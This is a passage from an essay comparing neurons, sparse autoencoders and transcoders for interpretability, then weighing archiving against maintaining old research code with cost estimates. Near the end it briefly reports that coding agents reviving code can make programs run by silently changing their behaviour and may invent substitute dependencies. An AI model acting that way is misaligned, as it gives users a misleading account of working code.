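Researchers turned to SAEs partly because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons had also put neurons at a disadvantage. An MLP computes one number per neuron and then mixes these numbers into a shorter output vector. Previous studies had often used the entries of this vector, rather than the individual neuron values, as the neuron baseline.

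Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The athlete that the managers like", for instance, the model should continue with "does" and not "do". They looked for a circuit, meaning a small set of units that is enough to produce the behavior when every other unit is held at its average value. They measured how well a circuit $C$ does this by its faithfulness:

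$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the strength of the model's preference for the correct verb, $M$ is the whole model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with all units held at their averages. A circuit that reproduces the behavior completely scores 1.

Circuits made of real neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries, but still somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE latents. Switching to RelP, a better way of estimating how much each unit matters, closed the remaining gap. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness. RelP needs one backward pass through the model, compared with ten for the earlier method.

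They also tried 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For most of them, changing a single neuron's activity switched the model's answer from the capital to the state.

Neurons therefore match SAEs on a simple grammatical task, and they need no training. But a circuit can still be too large for a person to understand. For the Dallas question, the method found 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. The evidence is also not fully independent of AxBench, because Wu and Arora led both studies.

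In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that imitate an MLP. Many of the transcoders' features were near-copies of single neurons, and in the later layers these copies accounted for about half or more of all feature activity. They then compared the transcoders with the MLP's own neurons, keeping only the most active neurons on each token and treating a neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate units.

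| Test | Which did better |
|---|---|
| Preserving the model's predictions | Neurons, after training a small correction; transcoders without it |
| Reconstructing the MLP's output | Transcoders |
| Sparse probing on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks | Neurons equal or better against all eight transcoders tested |
| Clear meaning at the strongest activations | About equal |
| Clear meaning across all activations | Transcoders |
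| Responding to a specific two-word phrase | Transcoders, for 75.6% of phrases against almost none |

The last test casts doubt on the probing result. Shabalin and Piotrowski used 1,500 two-word phrases, and the best neuron for each phrase detected it with an average AUC of 0.988. But the text that activated each of these neurons most strongly almost never contained the phrase. A neuron that responds to something related can classify a test set very well without representing the concept. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore don't take the neurons' success on the 113 tasks as proof that neurons represent those concepts.

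They also trained pairs of transcoders from different random seeds. In one pair, each transcoder had about a million features, but the two shared only about 22,000, and nearly half of those were copies of neurons. The MLP they were trained to imitate has 20,480 neuron units, counted the same way. So making a transcoder much wider adds few features that would appear again in another training run.

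This matters most for tracing a model's computation through its MLPs, and a record of scoped uses should now include neurons among the baselines for that use. It hardly affects the worked entry on dataset flaws, because that entry uses SAEs trained on the residual stream, and Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't study residual-stream SAEs.

Neurons can also be a starting point for other methods. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) builds features from groups of neurons that work together. These features match SAEs on interpretability tests and steer better than SAEs or the difference in means.

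### How many neurons make sense?

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, published an essay claiming that neural networks are "already clean". He thinks, for example, that one neuron in an image model detects pointed shapes, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. The neuron responds to both cat faces and car fronts, and has long been a standard example of unrelated concepts sharing a neuron. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, he estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main job.

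Cammarata also went back to GPT-2 XL, where in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The sample is large enough that chance could move that figure by only about four percentage points in either direction. It is less certain what counts as one meaning. Neel Nanda thinks the essay's definition is too loose and that several of its examples still mix concepts. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work solid but points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. They come from different models as well as different methods. Cammarata had promised a technical paper, which should make the definition easier to judge.

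Other researchers still treat mixed neurons, which respond to more than one concept, as the main obstacle. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, describe the problem as widespread and use several cooperating AI agents to explain these neurons. Their view and Cammarata's may differ less than they seem to. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's strongest activations usually have a clear meaning but its weaker ones often don't, so whether a neuron looks mixed depends on how many of its weaker activations one counts.

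By then, there was enough interest in neurons for Neuronpedia to return to its original subject. On 9 November 2026 it announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models, with 1.3 million explanations from the community. Even if every explanation covers a different neuron, about 85% of the neurons have none. The same announcement introduced ICA Lens. *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations* describes it as a method that looks for meaningful directions without training a large dictionary. It relies on a direction for a specific topic or phrase being active in a few contexts and inactive in most, unlike a random direction. Smith and colleagues had asked for this kind of less compute-intensive alternative, but it needs the same comparisons with simple baselines as SAEs did.

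### What larger models might change

None of the steering experiments above used a model with more than nine billion parameters or one released after 2024. Jørgensen and Hansen used the same model as AxBench, so their improvement comes from using SAEs better rather than from steering a better model.

AxBench itself includes a small comparison across model sizes. From the 2B model to the 9B model, the score for SAEs stayed at about 0.16 or 0.17, while the score for prompting rose from 0.71 to 1.07, so the gap grew from 0.55 to 0.91. This makes sense if larger models are better at following instructions, which would help prompting directly. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the two tests differed in more than model size. They used different concepts and layers, and for the smaller model Wu and colleagues had to use SAEs trained on its base version.

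The best evidence across model sizes concerns neurons. In the late layers of Gemma 3, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that near-copies of neurons made up 5.9% of a transcoder's features in the 1B model and 37.1% in the 27B model. Their share of all activity rose from 57.9% to 82.8%. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the increase to the larger models having more neurons to copy, while the transcoders had the same number of features at every size. If they are right, the increase is not evidence that neurons become more meaningful as models grow.

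Their main results also cover only dense models, in which every token passes through the whole network. Many of the strongest open-weight models are mixtures of experts and have far more neurons. In one such model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, neurons responded to the right two-word phrase 20.1% of the time, while neurons in the dense models almost never did. The transcoders' rate was still much higher, at 75.6%, but the result suggests that findings from dense models may not hold for newer models.

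Few studies compare SAEs across model sizes, but the materials for more exist. Since May 2026, Neuronpedia has hosted Alibaba's SAEs for Qwen 3.5 9B, which would allow a steering test on a newer model of the same size. Gemma Scope 2 covers five sizes of Gemma 3, so a group could run Jørgensen and Hansen's pipeline on each, using one fixed list of tags, and rerun prompting and LoRA for comparison. The larger models would take longer than the 9B model did, but a single forum would probably be enough to show whether the gap to prompting keeps growing.

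## When is it better to archive a method than to maintain it?

Running a steering test on every size of Gemma 3 is feasible only because people have kept SAEs and their loaders working. There is a serious case that those people should have worked on something else.

### The case against upkeep

Smith and colleagues speculated that the interpretability community was "somewhat over invested in SAEs". They argued that a large investment made the most sense while SAEs might still transform everything else people wanted from interpretability. With that hope mostly gone, they planned to compare versions of a model to see what had changed, study models trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length before answering. Anyone who can repair an SAE loader could probably contribute to one of these projects, and such people are scarce. Lin wrote in 2025 that Neuronpedia's collaborations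 with researchers didn't scale well because his team had too little engineering time.

This is a strong argument against a large SAE research program but a weaker one against upkeep, since Smith and colleagues still wanted existing SAEs kept available. A field can easily overinvest in new kinds of SAE while doing too little to keep the old ones loadable.

Some upkeep also serves newer methods, including those that compete with SAEs. When Neuronpedia added AxBench, the benchmark on which prompting beat SAEs, it built a way to explore and search "concepts", an alternative to SAE latents. In 2026 Neuronpedia listed the AxBench release alongside transcoders and many sets of SAEs. This shared benefit is a reason to maintain the website and the code for collecting activations, but not a loader for an obsolete SAE format, which only helps people who use that format.

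Good tools may also attract newcomers to a weak method. A student can load a public SAE with one line of code, type in a sentence and get a list of labeled latents, whereas a linear probe needs labeled examples that someone must collect. The student may well pick the SAE because it's easier to start with and then spend a year on a method that many experts have left. Experts can also invest in a method before it's clear how well it works. Smith and colleagues write that they and much of the field put a lot of energy into SAEs this way. A warning on the download page would help a little, but people skip warnings. Maintainers could do more by making the baseline equally convenient, for example with a function that trains a linear probe on the same activations and prints its score beside the SAE's.

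A list of remaining uses can also let a method's supporters avoid ever admitting that it failed. If sparse autoencoders (SAEs) lose at detection, supporters can say they are still useful for discovery, and if a probe then finds the same dataset flaw, supporters can say SAEs are more convenient. Smith and colleagues found the shortage of clear successes concerning. The few applications that beat a proper baseline mostly came from niche or contrived settings, often with simple concepts such as whether a text is a regular expression (a pattern for searching text). They thought better examples should be easier to find if SAEs were a big step forward.

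One protection is for the maintainers to stop supporting a use if nobody has re-tested its entry or reported using it for, say, two years. They could resume support if somebody makes a new case for it. It also helps to publish the failure prominently, as the DeepMind team did, so that nobody confuses the remaining uses with what the method was originally meant to do.

There is little reason to maintain a method when another that needs fewer resources already does its remaining job. For example, such alternatives can already flag harmful prompts, and better SAE loaders won't change that. An existing SAE may still be worth a quick look, but that only justifies keeping the files. Paying somebody to update the code every year is justified only if the method has a use for which the alternatives fail.

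### Neuronpedia closes its game

Neuronpedia's early game was a full role-playing game, with pixel art, collectibles, leaderboards and an item shop. Language models scored the players' explanations of neurons, and the team hoped to use the results to fine-tune models that could explain neurons accurately. The team also hoped to interest the general public in AI safety, so the game required no technical knowledge.

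Neuronpedia closed the game in early 2024, even though players often outscored GPT-4. Lin explained that the game served one facet of one research question, while the team wanted to help more researchers with a wider range of interests. The project had one full-time engineer and a year of funding, according to *Announcing Neuronpedia*, so it could hardly have done that and maintained the game too.

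Much of the work carried over. In his Manifund funding application, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, Lin wrote that the infrastructure he had built and what he had learned were helping him move much faster on the new plan. An applicant has a reason to say so, but the claim is plausible because a website for browsing neurons needs many of the same parts as one for browsing latents. Closing the game also didn't prevent Neuronpedia from returning to neurons when interest in them revived in 2026.

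The decision was easier because the team could drop the game and keep the rest. Goodfire similarly deprecated its interface but left the SAE weights online. Most projects have parts like these, which can be maintained at different levels.

### Four levels of upkeep

| Level | What people still do | What it keeps possible |
|---|---|---|
| Active development | Add new types of SAE, support new models, write new labels, fix bugs | Using the method on the newest models, and finding out whether a better version would overturn an old verdict |
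| Compatibility fixes only | Run the tests after each library upgrade and repair what breaks, but add nothing | Using existing SAEs in current software, next to current baselines |
| Frozen archive | Store the weights, language model, settings, test values and a complete pinned environment, then leave them alone | Repeating old results, and searching new datasets with the old model, for as long as hardware will run it |
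| Withdrawal | Close the service or mark the code as unsupported, and publish the reasons and a recommended alternative | Learning from the written record. Anyone who wants the method back has to rebuild it |

Freezing a method in an archive instead of continuing compatibility fixes mostly affects people who want to combine the method with something new. They can still run an old sparse autoencoder, for example, but they can't easily use it in the same program as this year's baseline.

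It is better to withdraw a method when using it does harm. For example, a safety monitor may miss so many problems that its users feel safer than they are. It is also better to withdraw a method when a cheaper one is better at everything. Neither is a reason to delete the only copy of weights that were expensive to train, because somebody may want them to check old papers.

### How often does old research code still run?

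A frozen archive is a good choice only if people can get the method running again when they need it. ReScience's *Ten Years Reproducibility Challenge* tested this for scientific code in general. The organizers invited researchers to run the code behind an article they had published before 2010 on a modern machine, changing as little as possible, and to report what it took. Researchers had to use the original version even if they had since improved it. The organizers expected most attempts to fail.

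The published results look much better than that. ReScience C, the journal that ran the challenge, lists 22 reports, and only two are marked in their titles as failed reproductions. The journal classes four of the 22 as replications, so those may involve some new code. Five of the programs were in Fortran, and one was in Applesoft BASIC, a language for early Apple computers.

But the participants chose which paper to revive. Broman (2020) says in *ten year reproducibility challenge* that he picked his 2003 study of tuberculosis bacteria partly because he expected the analyses to be compact and not too time-consuming. People who had lost their code also had less reason to take part, since the organizers warned that an article reporting only the loss wouldn't be very exciting. The challenge therefore shows that a motivated author can often revive old code, but it doesn't show how often a stranger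 could.

*Active Maintenance* (Peer, Orr and Coppock, 2020) examined 20 studies drawn at random from a Yale archive of political science. All had worked when they entered the archive, at most about ten years earlier. Thirteen still ran in full, and seven had errors. Six of the seven had errors that a user who knew the software well could have fixed, and three had errors that nobody could resolve without more information, so some had both kinds.

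Repairs can be quick if the author is still available. The code for another study in the archive, dated May 2018, had stopped working by October 2019 because an R package had dropped a function. The repair took about ten emails and an hour of the author's time. Peer and colleagues say that close working relationships between the archive's staff and its researchers made this easier.

*A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (Trisovic, Lau and colleagues, 2021) found worse results for R files from the Harvard Dataverse, another research archive. On the first run, 74% crashed, and 56% still crashed after automatic cleaning for common errors. The Yale staff's checks on arrival may explain part of the difference. The programming language may also explain part of it, since 18 of the 20 Yale studies used Stata, a commercial statistics package. The Yale staff had also added R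 versions of eleven older studies, eight of which no longer ran.

*Reproducibility is a Process, not an Achievement* (Lin and Zhang, 2020) provides the best evidence for freezing the whole environment. In 2015, a project collected scripts for seven search engines, each supposed to reproduce published results with a single command. Four years later, five of the seven systems worked on a server from 2017, though some scores differed slightly. Only one worked on a server from 2019, which had newer versions of the compiler and Java. Debugging got two more working there.

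Written build instructions for the environment aren't enough, because they usually tell the computer to download files. Nourry and Higo (2026), in *RELAY*, tried to rebuild 14,159 historical versions of open-source programs, all of which came with build instructions, and 69.7% of the builds failed. Some failed because package repositories had removed old versions or download addresses had disappeared. An archive should therefore contain the finished environment, with every package inside it. Peer and colleagues also cite a criticism of this approach, that a sealed environment reproduces the old result but is hard to take apart and combine with anything else.

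### Code tied to a large model

Most of this evidence comes from programs that run on a CPU, while work with SAEs usually needs a GPU, compatible versions of PyTorch and the GPU drivers, and a large language model. Only one of the 22 challenge reports concerns Python, the language of nearly all SAE code. Many SAE experiments are in notebooks, and *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) cites a study in which over 90% of published Jupyter notebooks didn't document their external dependencies.

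*ResearchEnvBench* (March 2026) is closer to the case of SAEs. It tests whether AI agents can build a working environment for AI research code, including the right combination of hardware and software versions. The best agents fell well short, mostly because they missed dependencies or chose incompatible versions. Newer agents would presumably do better.

*Sustainable computational science* (2017), an account of ReScience's early years, says a replication's long-term value lies more in the written article than in the code. A competent scientist should be able to redo the work from the article 20 years later. That scientist could reimplement the SAE method from an article but couldn't recover a particular SAE, because no article contains its trained weights.

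If the weights have survived, an SAE is probably easier to revive than most research code. A programmer with the settings and a few test values could rewrite the encoder and decoder in an afternoon and check that the result was right. Experiments that rely on a hosted model are harder to revive. If a company retires the language model that judged the answers in a steering test, users can't restore that judge from their own archive.

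### Upkeep against the cost of revival

A rough calculation shows what the choice between compatibility fixes and a frozen archive depends on. Let $u$ be the extra yearly cost of the fixes, $p$ the chance in any year that somebody needs the method, $R$ the cost of reviving it from the archive, and $D$ the harm from the delay. Archiving is cheaper on average if

$$u > p\,(R + D)$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that maintaining a method costs $10,000 a year and there is a 20% chance each year that somebody needs it. Reviving it from an archive would take an engineer three weeks and cost $15,000, and the delay to the investigation would do $20,000 worth of harm. The expected cost of archiving is then 0.2 × $35,000, or $7,000 a year, so archiving is better. Maintaining the method would become worthwhile if the chance of need rose above about 29%.

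| Change to the assumptions | Expected yearly cost of archiving | Yearly upkeep | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7,000 | $10,000 | Archive |
| A simpler method would do the job three times out of four | $1,750 | $10,000 | Archive |
| The delay does $200,000 of harm | $43,000 | $10,000 | Upkeep |
| Ten groups each have a 20% chance of needing the method | $70,000 | $10,000 | Upkeep |
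| The weights are lost, and retraining costs $500,000 | $104,000 | $10,000 | Upkeep, or just a second copy of the weights |
| Coding agents cut revival to three days | $1,400 | $4,000 | Archive |

The number of possible users matters a lot, because the maintainers pay for upkeep once, but every group that needs an archived method pays to revive it. Even if the first group to repair the code shared it and the others then had no costs, archiving would cost about $31,000 a year with ten groups. This is a good reason to maintain a shared library such as SAELens and to archive a notebook that only one paper used.

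The harm from delay is the hardest number to estimate. A three-week delay may hardly matter to a student, but a company deciding whether to release a model that behaves strangely could lose far more than $20,000, or release the model without the answer. People tend to overstate the chance that the method will be needed, because they count every time the problem might come up instead of only the times when a current alternative would fail.

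Coding agents are likely to reduce the work of both reviving and maintaining methods. Nourry and Higo used a language model to write repair rules that each work on many broken builds. The rules helped restore 231 builds in three months when a researcher guided the process, and a fully automatic version restored 238 in two weeks. The age of a build had no consistent relationship with whether it could be repaired, which is encouraging for anyone who plans to leave code alone for years. But agents that worked one at a time on 57 builds the rules couldn't fix restored only 10 to 16 of them.

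Agents also differ in how much help they need. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code fixed compatibility problems without being asked, while Codex did so consistently only after the researchers added instructions.

In the last row of the table, agents cut the revival from three weeks to three days, which reduces its cost to $3,000 and the harm from delay to $4,000. Upkeep falls only to $4,000, assuming a maintainer still has to read every change. Upkeep would then be justified only if the chance of needing the method exceeded 57%. If agents also cut upkeep to $2,000, a fifth of its original cost, the threshold would return to 29%. Cheaper rebuilding therefore favors archiving only if upkeep doesn't become cheaper at the same rate.

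The calculation also assumes that the revived code gives the right answers. An agent can make a program run by changing what the program does, and the user might not notice. Nourry and Higo prevented some of this by forbidding changes to the program itself, and they checked that an input known to crash the old version still crashed it. *RepoRescue* (2026) counts a repair as valid only if it preserves the old code's behavior on that code's own tests. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* examines what agents do when no correct setup exists, and its title suggests that they may invent a substitute.

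If one revival in ten contains an unnoticed error, and each such error does $100,000 of harm, the average cost of a revival rises by $10,000. The yearly cost of archiving with agents then rises from $1,400 to $3,400, nearly as much as upkeep. Checking revivals against stored test values would catch many of these errors.
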